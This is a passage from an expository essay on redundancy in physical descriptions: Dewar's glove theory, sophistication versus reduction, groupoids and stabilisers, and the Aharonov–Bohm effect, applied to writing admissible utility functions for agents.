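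Part of the explanation is probably that EPIC ignores shaping, which can affect a learner with limited training. In the three-state example, R gives a higher reward for the first step of the worse route, and R′ gives a higher reward for the first step of the better one. An agent that plans perfectly will go through B under either reward, but one that is still learning may find the better route sooner under R′. R and R′ are therefore equivalent for an ideal optimizer, but treating them as equivalent can lead to wrong predictions about what training will produce.

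### Adding utilities

Scaling a single agent's utility never changes its choices, but when we add two agents' utilities, the relative scale of those utilities can determine the result. Suppose the two agents must choose one of four options together.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent two | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum, each range scaled to 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
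| Sum, each standard deviation scaled to 1 | 2.38 | 2.24 | 2 | 0 |

Both utilities already have a range of 1, so scaling by range selects option 2. Their standard deviations are about 0.42 and 0.5, so dividing by these gives more weight to agent one and selects option 1. Option 1 wins if agent two's utility has less than 0.9 times the weight of agent one's, and option 2 wins if it has more.

EPIC's correlation divides each canonical reward by its standard deviation, and STARC permits division by the range, max J − min J. Either convention is acceptable for measuring how similar two agents' preferences are, though the numerical distances differ. But if we add the agents' normalized rewards to choose an option for both, the two conventions can give opposite answers, so choosing between them becomes a substantive decision.

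When we add two agents' utilities, we only need to choose their relative scale, and some comparisons don't depend even on that. Option 2 is better than option 3 for agent one and equally good for agent two, so it has the higher sum whatever positive weights we use. Adding a constant to either utility is harmless because it changes every sum by the same amount. Potential shaping is also harmless when the two rewards have the same discount factor, because their sum is then shaped by Φ₁ + Φ₂.

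The normalisations also depend on which options are on the list. If we delete option 4, which neither agent would choose, scaling by standard deviation selects option 2 instead of option 1. If we scale by range, adding a fifth option with utilities 0 and −1 doubles agent two's range and halves its weight, which changes the selection to option 1.

Under Jeffrey's theory, agreeing to scale each agent's utilities by their range still does not determine the sum. If we scale the weather desirabilities to run from 0 to 1, cloud has the value 0.5 under V and 0.75 under V′, although both functions fit the same preferences. When we add another agent's utilities, the weather with the highest total could therefore depend on c.

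We could avoid the choice of scale by multiplying gains instead of adding utilities, as in John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. If option 4 is what happens when the agents fail to agree, the products of their gains are 0, 0.1, 0 and 0, so option 2 wins. Rescaling either utility multiplies all four products by the same number. But this method requires a fallback outcome, and it favours an agent that loses little if the negotiations fail. Neither agent's preferences determine the relative scale, so someone who adds utilities has to defend it as a judgment about how much each agent's gains and losses should count.

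## Sophistication: keeping the redundant models and changing when they count as the same

The third strategy, sophistication, changes only the rule for when two descriptions represent the same situation. A utility function is then admissible if it gives the same value to any two descriptions that the rule counts as the same. Dewar introduced the idea with a small theory whose only objects are gloves.

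### Left gloves and right gloves

The theory has two predicates, L for "left-handed" and R for "right-handed". Its two axioms are that every glove is L or R and that no glove is both. A *model* of the theory is a set of gloves divided into an L part and an R part.

Exchanging "left" and "right" throughout keeps both axioms true and turns every model into a different one. Suppose this exchange is redundant, so that it matters which gloves are of the same kind but not which kind we call "right". (The example ignores the weak nuclear force, which does distinguish left from right.) Three gloves a, b and c have 2³ = 8 models, which the exchange groups into four orbits of two.

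Dewar's reduced theory drops L and R and uses a single relation Cxy, which holds when x and y have the same handedness. It has four axioms:

- every glove is congruent to itself;
- if x is congruent to y, then y is congruent to x;
- if x is congruent to y and y to z, then x is congruent to z;
- if x is not congruent to y and y is not congruent to z, then x is congruent to z.

The last axiom limits the gloves to two kinds. With three gloves the reduced theory has four models, one for each orbit.

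Dewar thinks reduction can lose an explanation. In the original theory we can define "congruent" as "both left or both right", and the first three axioms then follow from the definition, whereas in the reduced theory we have to assume them. Similarly, in electrostatics, if the electric field is the gradient of a potential, its curl must vanish, but if we describe only the field, we have to posit this as a law. Dewar grants that not everyone will count the definition as an explanation.

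The difference matters in practice to someone writing a utility function. Suppose an agent gets one point for every pair of gloves that are not congruent. With three gloves, the maximum score is 2, because the fourth axiom rules out all three pairs being incongruent. This is obvious from a list of the possible assignments of L and R, but someone who only counts the pairs could think the maximum is 3. The same mistake was possible with the ten distances between five particles.

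### Internal and external sophistication

The alternative is to keep L and R and make the exchange an *isomorphism*, a map that preserves all the structure a model has. Under the usual definition, an isomorphism between glove models must send left gloves to left gloves, so a model with one left and two right gloves is not isomorphic to a model with two left and one right.

*Internal sophistication* constructs new mathematical objects for which the exchange is an isomorphism. Each of Dewar's "de-handed" models consists of a set of gloves, its own set of two kinds, and a function that assigns to each kind its gloves. An isomorphism between two models matches their gloves and their kinds, with the kinds matched either way round, so long as gloves of one kind go to gloves of the matching kind. To evaluate a sentence containing "L" or "R", we must first choose which kind each letter stands for.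 If there are two gloves of one kind and one of the other, "there are exactly two right gloves" is true on one choice and false on the other, so it has no definite truth value, whereas "some two gloves are congruent" is true on both.

In *external sophistication*, we keep the original models and declare that the exchange now counts as an isomorphism. Dewar compares the internal and external methods to two ways of defining a vector space. We can define one internally, as a set with addition and scaling operations that obey certain axioms. Or we can start with lists of k numbers and declare that invertible linear maps are isomorphisms, so we ignore whatever those maps change. The internal method can take real invention, but the external method is nearly always available. Bradley and Weatherall point out that it only requires the declared isomorphisms to fit together consistently, for example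 by having inverses.

Neither method merges the two kinds. Dewar holds that the two kinds are distinct within any world that has both, but that there is no fact about which kind in one world is the same as which kind in another. If we arbitrarily match a kind in one world with a kind in another, the remaining two kinds must match each other. Bradley and Weatherall make a related point about space. Newtonian spacetime has symmetries that carry any place to any other, but it would be absurd to identify all those places, because we need different places to describe where different things are. Similarly, if we merged the two kinds of glove, any two gloves would match and we could not ask how many complete pairs there were.

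### Utilities for gloves

Let l and r be the numbers of left and right gloves. The utility function r is not admissible, because exchanging the names turns it into l. The size of the larger matching class, max(l, r), is admissible, and so is the number of complete pairs, min(l, r).

| Outcome | l | r | Right gloves | Right gloves after the exchange | Larger class | Complete pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
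| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An agent that counts right gloves prefers B, but after the exchange it prefers A. The exchange doesn't change the rankings given by the admissible utilities, although counting the gloves in the larger class ranks A higher and counting complete pairs ranks B higher. With n gloves, the larger class contains (n + |l − r|)/2 gloves and there are (n − |l − r|)/2 complete pairs, so for a fixed number of gloves these two utilities always give opposite rankings. If the agent wanted right gloves for a bare right hand, it should add the hand to the description, like the wall beside the vase, and count the gloves that fit.

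Dewar's isomorphisms can also shuffle the gloves. The utility "1 if a and b form a pair, and 0 otherwise" doesn't change when we exchange left and right, but it can change when we shuffle the gloves. If all isomorphic models represent the same situation, the four orbits for three gloves reduce to two: either all three gloves match or only two do. Someone who cares about a particular glove needs more than these two, so they should add whatever makes that glove special, such as its colour, to the models and require isomorphisms to preserve it.

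Like the circles on which the dart could land, the two situations for three gloves need not be equally probable. Suppose each of three gloves is independently left or right with equal probability. All three match in two of the eight models, so the expected size of the larger class is ¼ · 3 + ¾ · 2 = 2.25. An agent that gave the two situations equal probability would get 2.5. This mistake is easier to avoid with sophistication than with quotienting, because sophistication keeps the eight models and their probabilities.

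### Whether declaring models isomorphic is enough

Bradley and Weatherall report a 2020 objection by Martens and Read that external sophistication has, in Bertrand Russell's phrase, the advantages of theft over honest toil. Martens and Read argue that it lets us stipulate which maps preserve structure without saying what structure they preserve, which leaves the theory's *ontology*, its account of what exists, unclear. We can easily say what exchanging the gloves preserves, but it is much harder to say what gauge transformations preserve in electromagnetism. Dewar concedes that nobody would guess, just by looking at gauge transformations of the potential, that they preserve a *connection*, a rule for comparing phases at neighbouring points.

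Bradley and Weatherall don't find the stipulation suspicious. Mathematicians often introduce a new kind of object by describing it in the language of sets and then specifying which maps count as preserving its structure.

Jacobs also thinks that Martens and Read overstate the problem. He proposes that a theory is committed to everything definable from its structure. A theorem by Thomas Barrett implies that any relation that a theory's isomorphisms leave unchanged is *implicitly definable*, meaning that two models that agree on everything else must also agree on that relation. Internal and external sophistication have the same isomorphisms, so they have the same commitments. Jacobs adds that the theorem covers theories with ordinary predicates and relations, and still has to be extended to the geometrical objects physicists use.

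Jacobs nevertheless rejects external sophistication, because it fails his requirement that the mathematics represent a theory's commitments directly. We can check whether the theory is committed to a given quantity, but the theory does not list the quantities it is committed to. Jacobs compares this to a Freedom of Information request, which only helps people who know what to ask for. His example is Maxwellian spacetime. Earman defined its structure as whatever a certain collection of standards of unaccelerated motion have in common, although none of these standards is itself physically real. Weatherall later described the common element directly, as a standard of rotation.

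These complaints matter less when the task is to test a utility function, because we already have a quantity to test. External sophistication correctly rejects the number of right gloves and accepts the size of the larger class. But it does not help a designer who proposed the first quantity to come up with the second. An internally sophisticated or reduced theory gives the designer building blocks for a replacement.

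Another of Jacobs's criticisms is more serious for utility. He argues that external sophistication gets the order of explanation backwards, because we should call two models equivalent on the basis of what we think exists. Suppose the objects are patients, and L and R mean "living" and "dead". The same two axioms hold, exchanging L and R still turns models into models, and we can declare the exchange an isomorphism just as easily. The number of survivors would then be inadmissible. Bradley and Weatherall rightly say that a symmetry indicates redundancy only when combined with a view about which facts the theory should express. Even for gloves, someone persuaded by Immanuel Kant might want there to be a fact about whether a glove alone in the universe is left or right.

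### Whether reduction is any different

In electromagnetism, Dewar's reduced theory describes the electromagnetic field strength, and his internally sophisticated theory describes a connection on a *principal bundle*, a space that attaches a circle of possible phases to each point of spacetime. Bradley and Weatherall argue that the difference between "reduced" and "sophisticated" is unimportant here. They start from the glove example, where Dewar could distinguish between writing new axioms and reinterpreting the old ones. Physicists do not usually present field theories as axioms in a formal language, so reducing such a theory and sophisticating it internally both consist of inventing new mathematical objects and saying which of them are isomorphic.

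They add that the connection has less structure than the field strength, because changing every phase by the same constant amount is a non-trivial transformation that leaves the connection unchanged, and the theory of the field strength has no counterpart to it. If removing structure makes a theory reduced, the theory that Dewar calls sophisticated is the more reduced of the two. They maintain their conclusion in the accepted version of the paper, from 2026. But they recognise a real difference between either method and symplectic reduction, which produces a space whose points represent whole states of a system.

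In *What is this sophistication thing anyway?*, March and Read (2025) try to rescue the distinction between reduction and sophistication by defining both as relations rather than properties of a single theory. Each relation involves four things: an original theory, a new theory, a map from one to the other, and a set of symmetries of the original. Bradley and Weatherall explain that in a reduction the map turns each symmetry into the transformation that does nothing, whereas in a sophistication it turns them into isomorphisms. They object that having too much structure is a defect of a theory, or of its relation to the world, and they don't see how a relation to another theory could fix it.

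March and Read's definition is useful for utilities because an agent that adopts a new theory has to compare it with the old one anyway. Let F map old models to new ones, and let Ū be a utility function on the new models. Then U(M) = Ū(F(M)) is a utility function on the old ones.

- If F is a reduction, F(M) and F(gM) are the same model for every symmetry g. U is therefore invariant under these symmetries whatever Ū is.
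- If F is a sophistication, F(M) and F(gM) are isomorphic but may be different models. U is invariant only if Ū gives them the same value, so somebody has to check.

In the glove example, the exchange doesn't affect any function of the congruence relation. But a programmer could store the two kinds of glove in a de-handed model as a list, then write a utility function that counts the gloves of the kind listed first. Reordering the list would then change the utility, even though the gloves hadn't changed.

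This advantage of reduction is smaller than it looks, because reduction removes the need to check one set of transformations but we still have to check the rest. Bradley and Weatherall emphasise that reduced theories have isomorphic models too, since we can always shuffle the gloves in a model of the congruence theory. For example, "Glove a belongs to the larger class" is a statement in that theory, and shuffling can change whether it is true.

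Both theories also have the same admissible utilities. Dewar proved an equivalence between his de-handed models and the models of the congruence theory that matches each class of isomorphic models in one theory with exactly one such class in the other, so an agent that respects isomorphism has the same utilities to choose from in both. In this respect Bradley and Weatherall seem to be right, and the choice between the theories depends on what each makes easy to write and check.

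They agree that such practical considerations should decide. In *The Representational Role of Sophisticated Theories*, Bradley (2023) argues that sophisticated theories have representational benefits, which she considers a stronger reason to prefer them than the explanatory benefits Dewar proposes. In her later paper with Weatherall, she gives observers, reference systems and relations between subsystems as examples.

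Gloves in two boxes raise the same problem as the two pairs of bodies that separate agents described. One box contains two gloves of one kind and one of the other, the second contains two matching gloves, and nobody has compared gloves from different boxes. Together the boxes contain either four gloves of one kind and one of the other, which makes one complete pair, or three and two, which makes two pairs. A separate congruence relation for each box doesn't determine which. Two de-handed models don't either, but from them we can see that the missing information is a matching between the kinds in one box and the kinds in the other. There are only two possible matchings, so comparing one glove from each box is enough to determine which is correct.

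### Symmetries of a fixed background

In *Making Symmetry Explicit*, Gomes gives a criterion for when sophistication works. In many theories, all the models share a fixed background and differ only in the fields or bodies placed on it. Gomes requires the theory's symmetries to be *automorphisms* of this background, which are isomorphisms from the background to itself. Moving the fields by an automorphism then gives a model isomorphic to the original, without further stipulation. The criterion resembles Earman's principle that the symmetries of the laws should be symmetries of spacetime, but it also applies to backgrounds other than spacetime.

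The table applies it to examples that Jacobs and Dewar discuss.

| Background | Symmetry | Is it an automorphism of the background? |
|---|---|---|
| Newtonian spacetime, with a standard of rest | boost | no |
| Galilean spacetime | boost | yes |
| Potentials as real numbers, with a zero | adding a constant | no |
| Potentials on a line with no zero | adding a constant | yes |
| Two kinds named L and R | exchange | no |
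| Two kinds with no names | exchange | yes |

When the criterion holds, it also provides a way to write admissible utilities. If we build a utility function only from operations that the background supports, automorphisms cannot change its value. On a line with no zero, for example, we can subtract one point from another to get a number, but a point by itself is not a number. We can therefore easily write a utility that rewards a small potential difference between two bodies, but we cannot write one that rewards low potential, like the one for which Maxwell's charged vessel was a problem. A program that tracked the types of its quantities would report an error if we tried.

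A designer can still defeat this protection by choosing one point of the line and measuring potentials from it, which reintroduces a zero. Measuring from the potential of some object, such as the earth, is safe.

### Recognising the same situation

Gomes identifies two gaps that remain even when the criterion holds. First, sophistication implies that isomorphic models represent the same situation, but it doesn't provide a way to check whether two given models are isomorphic.

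Most utilities, like the area of a surface, avoid this gap because an agent can calculate them from the model it has. We can also test whether a utility function is admissible without having to recognise isomorphic models, because they are easy to produce. We take a model, exchange the names or shuffle the objects, and check whether the utility changes. A single change proves that the function is not admissible, but on a large collection of models, even many trials without a change may miss a failure.

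The gap matters when a utility refers to a particular example. Suppose the outcomes are networks of six computers, the names of the computers are redundant, and each computer has links to two others. The network could be a ring of six or two separate triangles. A utility equal to the number of links is 6 for both. But suppose the utility is 1 if the network has the same wiring as a blueprint and 0 otherwise. The agent then has to decide whether the network and the blueprint are isomorphic, and there are 6! = 720 ways to match their computers. If the blueprint is a ring, the agent can just check that each computer has two links and that every computer can reach every other. For more complicated networks, a shortcut like this may not be obvious, and for fields there is no finite list of matchings to search.

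An agent that learns from rated examples faces the same problem. If it stores people's ratings and later meets an isomorphic copy of a rated outcome, it may not recognise the copy and may give it a different value. The agent can avoid this by fitting a function of invariant features.

### Comparing parts of different outcomes

Gomes's second gap concerns models that are not isomorphic. An isomorphism matches each part of one model with a part of the other, but sophistication supplies no matching when there is no isomorphism. In the glove example, suppose one outcome has three gloves of one kind and one of the other, and a second outcome has two of each. The scarcer kind in the first outcome becomes more plentiful in the second, and the other kind less plentiful, however the kinds are matched, because the second outcome has equal numbers of both. If the second outcome instead had four gloves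 of one kind and none of the other, the scarcer kind could have gained three or lost one, depending on which kind it was matched with.

We can compare whole outcomes without such a matching, by calculating one utility for each outcome separately and comparing the numbers. But to say that a region is better off in A than in B, we have to find the same region in both outcomes.

For example, three otherwise identical regions lie on a ring, and rotations of the ring are redundant. Their welfare levels, in order around the ring, are 6, 3 and 0 in outcome A and 5, 4 and 1 in outcome B. The rotations give three ways to match the regions in A with those in B.

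| Matching | A's regions with 6, 3 and 0 get, in B | Regions worse off in B | Change in total | Sum of the sizes of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation | 5, 4, 1 | 1 | +1 | 3 |
| Rotation by one place | 4, 1, 5 | 2 | +1 | 9 |
| Rotation by two places | 1, 5, 4 | 1 | +1 | 11 |

The change in the total is the same in every row. If aᵢ is the welfare of region i in A, and a matching σ pairs it with a region whose welfare in B is b_σ(i), then

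Σᵢ (b_σ(i) − aᵢ) = Σᵢ bᵢ − Σᵢ aᵢ,

because the matching only changes the order in which we add B's numbers. An agent that maximises total welfare will therefore choose B without matching anything. An agent that chooses whatever is better for most regions will choose B on two of the matchings and A on the other. The region with 6 in A is worse off in B on every matching, but the answer for the region with 3 depends on the matching.

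The last column matters to an agent that tries to change the world as little as possible from some default outcome. The agent could use the smallest value over all the matchings, here 3, which is the same however the ring is rotated. But this assumes that the closest match is the right one. If one region's welfare rises from 0 to 6 and another's falls from 6 to 0, the smallest value may leave out much of the disruption.

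The outcomes of a choice usually share a past, which can supply the missing matching. We can describe each outcome by its present and future levels together, so that a redundant rotation must rotate both. If the regions now have 4, 3 and 2, only the rotation by zero leaves the present levels unchanged, so the first row of the table is the only matching left, and the region that now has 3 is definitely better off in B. If each region now has 3, every rotation leaves the present levels unchanged, and all three matchings remain possible. In general, a shared past determines the matching up to the past's stabiliser.

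Even with three equal regions, the agent can tell how many would gain compared with the present, because it makes that comparison within a single outcome. One region would gain in A, and two would gain in B. But the agent cannot use a shared past to match things that do not exist yet, such as colonies founded only after the choice. It can still compare the colonies' total welfare between outcomes. To claim that one colony would have done better under the other choice, though, it needs a separate account of which colony in the other outcome is that colony's counterpart.

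## Groupoids: recording how descriptions are identified

To compare parts of two outcomes, or gloves from two boxes, we need a particular transformation that carries one description to the other. Knowing that the descriptions are equivalent isn't enough, because there may be several such transformations. A *groupoid* includes these transformations, which a set of orbits leaves out.

A groupoid consists of objects and arrows between them. Two arrows compose when the first ends where the second starts, each object has an identity arrow, and each arrow has an inverse. When a group G acts on a set X of descriptions, the *action groupoid* X//G has the descriptions as its objects, with one arrow from x to y for every g in G such that gx = y.

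The arrows from x to itself make up the stabiliser of x. For any other description y in the orbit of x, the number of arrows from x to y, and so the number of ways to identify x with y, equals the size of the stabiliser. If h carries x to y, so does hs for every s in the stabiliser, and different choices of s give different products. Conversely, if g carries x to y, then h⁻¹g leaves x unchanged, so g is one of these products.

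Suppose two coins lie on a table and their order is redundant. The group contains the swap and the transformation that does nothing.

| Orbit | Descriptions | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | HH | do nothing, swap |
| One of each | HT, TH | do nothing |
| Two tails | TT | do nothing, swap |

The set of orbits is just three points, without the information that a swap changes HT but not HH.

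Gauge theory on a circle has a similar groupoid. Carrying a phase once round the circle changes it by an element h of the gauge group, called the *holonomy*. *2-Group Actions and Moduli Spaces of Higher Gauge Theory* (2019) describes the groupoid as G//G, in which a transformation g turns h into ghg⁻¹. In electromagnetism, the order of multiplication makes no difference, so ghg⁻¹ = h and every stabiliser is the whole group. In SU(2) theory, the stabiliser is the whole group if h is 1 or −1 and a circle of transformations otherwise.

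### Utilities on a groupoid

The additional arrows do not give an agent any new utility functions. A real-valued utility U respects every arrow if U(x) = U(y) whenever an arrow runs from x to y. Since an arrow runs from x to y exactly when they lie in the same orbit, the utilities that respect every arrow are the invariant ones, which are the functions on orbits. A second arrow from x to y only repeats the condition U(x) = U(y), and an arrow from x to itself requires only that U(x) = U(x).

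This argument relies on utilities being plain numbers, which transformations don't change. Stabilisers do restrict quantities that transform with the description. Suppose an agent has a rule for pushing a particle in a plane that must not depend on the choice of axes. When the particle is at the centre, every rotation leaves its position unchanged, so every rotation must also leave the push unchanged, which means the push must be zero. The slope of a smooth invariant utility had to be zero at the centre for the same reason.

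### Forgetful functors

A *functor* from one groupoid to another sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, in a way that respects following one arrow with another. John Baez and colleagues classified functors in 2004 by what they forget. A functor F forgets

- *structure*, if some arrow from F(x) to F(y) does not come from any arrow from x to y;
- *stuff*, if two different arrows from x to y become the same arrow;
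- *properties*, if some object of the second groupoid has no arrow connecting it to any F(x).

If F forgets nothing, the two groupoids are equivalent. The table shows the results of this test for three groupoids with the same four coin descriptions, where F sends each description to its orbit.

| Groupoid | Arrows from HH to itself | Arrows from HT to TH | What the functor forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
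| Every description counts as different | 1 | 0 | structure |
| At most one arrow between any two descriptions | 1 | 1 | nothing |
| Action groupoid | 2 | 1 | stuff |

Weatherall proposed in 2016 that a theory has excess structure if a functor from it to an empirically equivalent theory forgets structure. By this test, a version of electromagnetism that counts every potential as a different situation, as in the first row of the table, has excess structure. By comparing the theory of left and right gloves with the congruence theory, Bradley and Weatherall show that the glove theory has excess structure too.

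Nguyen, Teh and Wells (2017), in *Why surplus structure is not superfluous*, argue that this is not what physicists mean when they call gauge theory redundant. Physicists already treat potentials related by a gauge transformation as equivalent, yet still say the theory contains something extra. Nguyen and colleagues identify this extra content with the stuff that the action groupoid has and the set of orbits lacks. In electromagnetism, it consists of the constant changes of phase, which leave every potential unchanged, and their combinations with other gauge transformations. They add that these constant changes are responsible for charge conservation once the theory includes charged matter.

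Bradley and Weatherall (2019) reply in *On Representational Redundancy, Surplus Structure, and the Hole Argument* that this stuff is nearly the opposite of structure. A functor going the other way, from the three coin orbits to the action groupoid, chooses one description for each orbit. No arrow between orbits maps to the swap of HH, so this functor forgets structure. By Weatherall's test, the set of orbits has more structure than the action groupoid. Weatherall first claimed that the two versions of electromagnetism were equivalent, but later corrected this.

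Their explanation is that structure limits how we can use a mathematical object to represent something. In a plane of vectors without lengths or angles, any non-zero vector can represent north. If the plane has lengths and angles, and directions must have length 1, only vectors of length 1 can represent north, and once we choose one, only two vectors can represent east. If the plane also has a fixed pair of vectors for north and east, there is no choice left.

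Bradley and Weatherall also distinguish several kinds of redundancy, which create different risks for a utility function. When one description can represent a situation in several ways, as HH does with the coins in either order, there is no risk, because there is only one description to evaluate. When different but isomorphic descriptions represent the same situation, as HT and TH do, we can check the utility against the theory's arrows. The risk is greatest when the theory lacks an arrow it should have. In an example they borrow from James Ladyman, coloured billiard balls represent gas particles, which have no colour. If the theory's arrows preserve colour, a utility that rewards red balls respects every arrow but still depends on surplus structure.

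### Weighting orbits

Stabilisers matter when an agent assigns probabilities to orbits. Suppose someone tosses the two coins, and the agent's utility is 1 if they show one head and one tail and 0 otherwise. If the agent gives the three orbits equal weight, its expected utility is 1/3. If it gives the four descriptions equal weight, its expected utility is 1/2. The agent would accept a guaranteed utility of 0.4 instead of the toss if it weighted orbits equally, but not if it weighted descriptions equally.

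We can also get 1/2 from the orbits by weighting each one by one over the size of its stabiliser. Two heads and two tails then have weight ½ each, and one of each has weight 1, which is half the total. This works for any finite group and finite set of descriptions, because the orbit of x has |G|/|Stab(x)| members, where |Stab(x)| is the size of the stabiliser of x. The weights are therefore proportional to the sizes of the orbits, and for any invariant utility U,

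[Σ U(x)/|Stab(x)|] / [Σ 1/|Stab(x)|] = (1/|X|) Σ U(x),

where the sums on the left take one x from each orbit and the sum on the right takes every x in X. The rule also gives the right probabilities for three gloves when both shuffling them and exchanging left and right are redundant. The stabiliser has 6 members if all three gloves match and 2 if only two match, so the probabilities are ¼ and ¾.

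The correct weighting depends on how the outcome comes about. Two fair, independent tosses make the four descriptions equally likely. If someone instead draws at random one of three cards marked "two heads", "one of each" and "two tails", and arranges the coins to match, the three orbits are equally likely.

If the agent doesn't know the mechanism, it can imagine painting a dot on one coin. The order of the coins would still be redundant, but there would now be four orbits, each with a trivial stabiliser, and both rules would give one head and one tail a probability of 1/2. The dot would therefore raise that probability from 1/3 to 1/2 for an agent that weights orbits equally, but leave it at 1/2 for one that uses stabiliser weights. Since paint doesn't affect how a coin lands, this is a good reason to use stabiliser weights for tossed coins and other independent objects that someone could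 mark.

Nobody can mark a photon, so the argument doesn't apply to photons. Under the statistics Satyendra Nath Bose introduced in 1924, two photons in thermal equilibrium that share two states of equal energy have a 1/3 probability of being in different states.

The weights also depend on having the right arrows. Bradley and Weatherall raise the worry that anyone could make a theory seem to have less structure by adding arrows that do nothing. Duplicating both arrows from TT to itself would lower the weight of two tails from ½ to ¼ and raise the probability of one head and one tail to 4/7. The swap belongs in the groupoid because it exchanges two actual coins, but the duplicates don't correspond to anything.

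For continuous groups, the agent needs the Faddeev–Popov factor as well as the stabilisers, because the circles on which the dart could land all have a trivial stabiliser but different probabilities.

### Gluing descriptions of regions

An agent that describes a situation region by region has to combine the descriptions, and the result can depend on arrows that a set of orbits leaves out.

Suppose each of two strips of paper has a red side and a blue side, and turning a strip over gives another description of the same strip. We tape the strips together at both ends to make a loop. At each joint, the colours either match or don't. Turning over one strip changes both joints, so the number of mismatches stays even or stays odd. If it is even, the loop is an ordinary band, and if it is odd, the loop is a Möbius band, which has a half twist. Someone who wanted a belt without a twist couldn't tell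 which loop they had from the orbits of the separate strips, because each orbit specifies only "a strip".

Electromagnetic potentials on a circle have the same property. Two arcs can cover the circle, overlapping in two short segments, one in the east and one in the west.

1. A gauge transformation can reduce any potential on an arc to zero, by taking θ to be the integral of the potential from one end of the arc. All the potentials on an arc therefore lie in one orbit.
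2. If we take the quotient on each arc before gluing, each arc has only one possible state. There is only one way to combine them, so all potentials on the circle count as the same situation.
3. If we keep the arrows, we also have to choose a gauge transformation in each overlap that carries the zero potential on one arc to the zero potential on the other. Only constant phases do this, so we choose exp(iα) in the east and exp(iβ) in the west.
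4. Changing the phase by a constant on either arc shifts α and β by the same amount. The difference α − β therefore stays the same, and it gives the change of phase round the circle.

With a suitable choice of direction, this change of phase is exp(iqΦ), where Φ is the total magnetic flux through the circle. Taking quotients too early loses the flux, even though it measurably affects electrons that pass round a solenoid. The phase determines Φ only up to multiples of 2π/q. As *Gauge equivalence classes of flat connections in the Aharonov-Bohm effect* explains, the gauge transformations around a solenoid fall into classes, one for each whole number of times the phase can wind. Each winding changes the integral of the potential round the circle by 2π/q, so adding 2π/q to the flux makes no difference outside the solenoid.

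Benini, Schenkel and Schreiber (2017), in *The stack of Yang-Mills fields on Lorentzian manifolds*, give a general rule for gluing, which they credit to Hollander. A field on the whole space consists of a field on each region and a gauge transformation on each overlap. Where three regions meet, transforming from the first to the second and then to the third must have the same effect as transforming directly. They warn that replacing fields by their gauge orbits destroys this way of gluing. Gauge fixing need not destroy it. They show that if certain equations have solutions, the fields in Lorenz gauge, together with all the gauge transformations between them, are equivalent to the full collection of fields.

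### Whether surplus structure is indispensable

Nguyen and colleagues use gluing to explain how something redundant can be essential to a theory. They require a gauge theory to include the fields that physicists study on spaces more complicated than a single simple region, such as the field on a sphere around a magnetic monopole. They also require it to be local, meaning that we can construct every such field by gluing fields on simple regions. They argue that a theory can meet both requirements only if its regional versions include every gauge transformation.

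In their example, two regions cover the sphere, each leaving out one pole, and they overlap in a band round the equator. A gauge transformation on the band relates the potentials A₁ and A₂ of the two regions. In units where q is 1, the number of times its phase winds round the band is the monopole's charge,

n = (1/2π) ∮ (A₁ − A₂).

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that constructing all the charges requires all the gauge transformations. They say that if each pair of potentials had at most one arrow between them, we could construct only one charge.

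This conclusion doesn't seem to follow. Since the band is in one piece, any two gauge transformations that carry A₂ to A₁ differ only by a constant phase, which does not affect the winding number. This agrees with the formula, in which n depends only on the potentials. A different charge requires a different pair of potentials, and one arrow for each pair would be enough.

The circle is a better example, because its arcs overlap in two places and the constant phases there can differ. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the version of locality they use for the monopole, stated in terms of the force field, does not cover such cases. *Symmetries as Isomorphisms* (2024) argues that a theory that counts gauge transformations as isomorphisms can account for these cases, and is not equivalent to a theory of the standard invariant quantities. *Separability in gauge theories* (Dougherty 2016) similarly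 finds that locality depends on the structure of the category of models, not on whether a theory assigns properties to points or to curves.

Bradley and Weatherall accept that the regional theories need all the gauge transformations, but they dispute the conclusion drawn from this. They argue that allowing at most one arrow between any two potentials amounts to choosing a zero of phase at every point. No continuous choice of this kind exists over a whole sphere around a monopole, so a theory that requires one has too much structure. They compare this requirement to requiring coordinates that cover all of spacetime, which is possible in special relativity but not in every model of general relativity. On this view, the theory's need for the extra arrows is unsurprising, because they remove structure.

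Both sides therefore recommend the same groupoid, and an agent can use it without deciding whether to call its arrows surplus. The need for these arrows is consistent with the proof that every admissible utility is a function on orbits, as long as the agent glues the arcs together before taking the quotient. On the whole circle, each value of exp(i(α − β)) corresponds to one orbit, so cos(α − β) is a function on those orbits. If the agent takes the quotient first, each arc has only one orbit, and cos(α − β) is not a function of the orbits on the separate arcs.

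## Locality: the Aharonov–Bohm effect and utilities summed over regions

Taking the quotient separately on each arc of a circle loses the magnetic flux through the circle. Electrons that pass around a solenoid respond to that flux, so an agent may have good reason to value it. Scoring each region separately and adding the scores is often convenient, but a change in flux that leaves every region's own state the same cannot change the sum.

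### How the flux shifts the fringes

A solenoid is a long coil of wire that produces a magnetic field inside and almost none outside. In 1959 Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm predicted that this field affects electrons that never enter it. Others had noticed the effect earlier, and *The Aharonov-Bohm effect* (Gomes, 2025) mentions a 1939 talk by Walter Franz. The steps below mostly follow *Deflating the Aharonov-Bohm Effect* (Wallace, 2014).

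1. A beam of electrons splits in two. One half passes to the left of the solenoid and the other to the right, and they meet again at a screen.
2. The screen is bright where the two waves arrive in step and dark where they arrive half a cycle apart, which produces a pattern of fringes.
3. A potential **A** changes the phase of a wave along its path by (e/ħ)∫**A**·d**x**, apart from a conventional sign. Here e is the size of the electron's charge and ħ is Planck's constant h divided by 2π.
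4. The phase difference between the two waves therefore changes by the integral along one path minus the integral along the other. This is the integral round the closed loop that the paths form.
5. By Stokes' theorem, the loop integral equals the magnetic flux Φ through the loop.

The change in the phase difference is therefore

Δ = (e/ħ) ∮ **A**·d**x** = 2πΦ/(h/e).

A gauge transformation changes **A** by a gradient, whose integral round a closed loop is zero, so Δ is invariant. If the flux is h/e, about 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ weber, Δ is a full cycle. The fringes then move by one spacing, and the pattern looks the same as with no flux. If the flux is half as large, the fringes move by half a spacing, so bright and dark fringes swap places.

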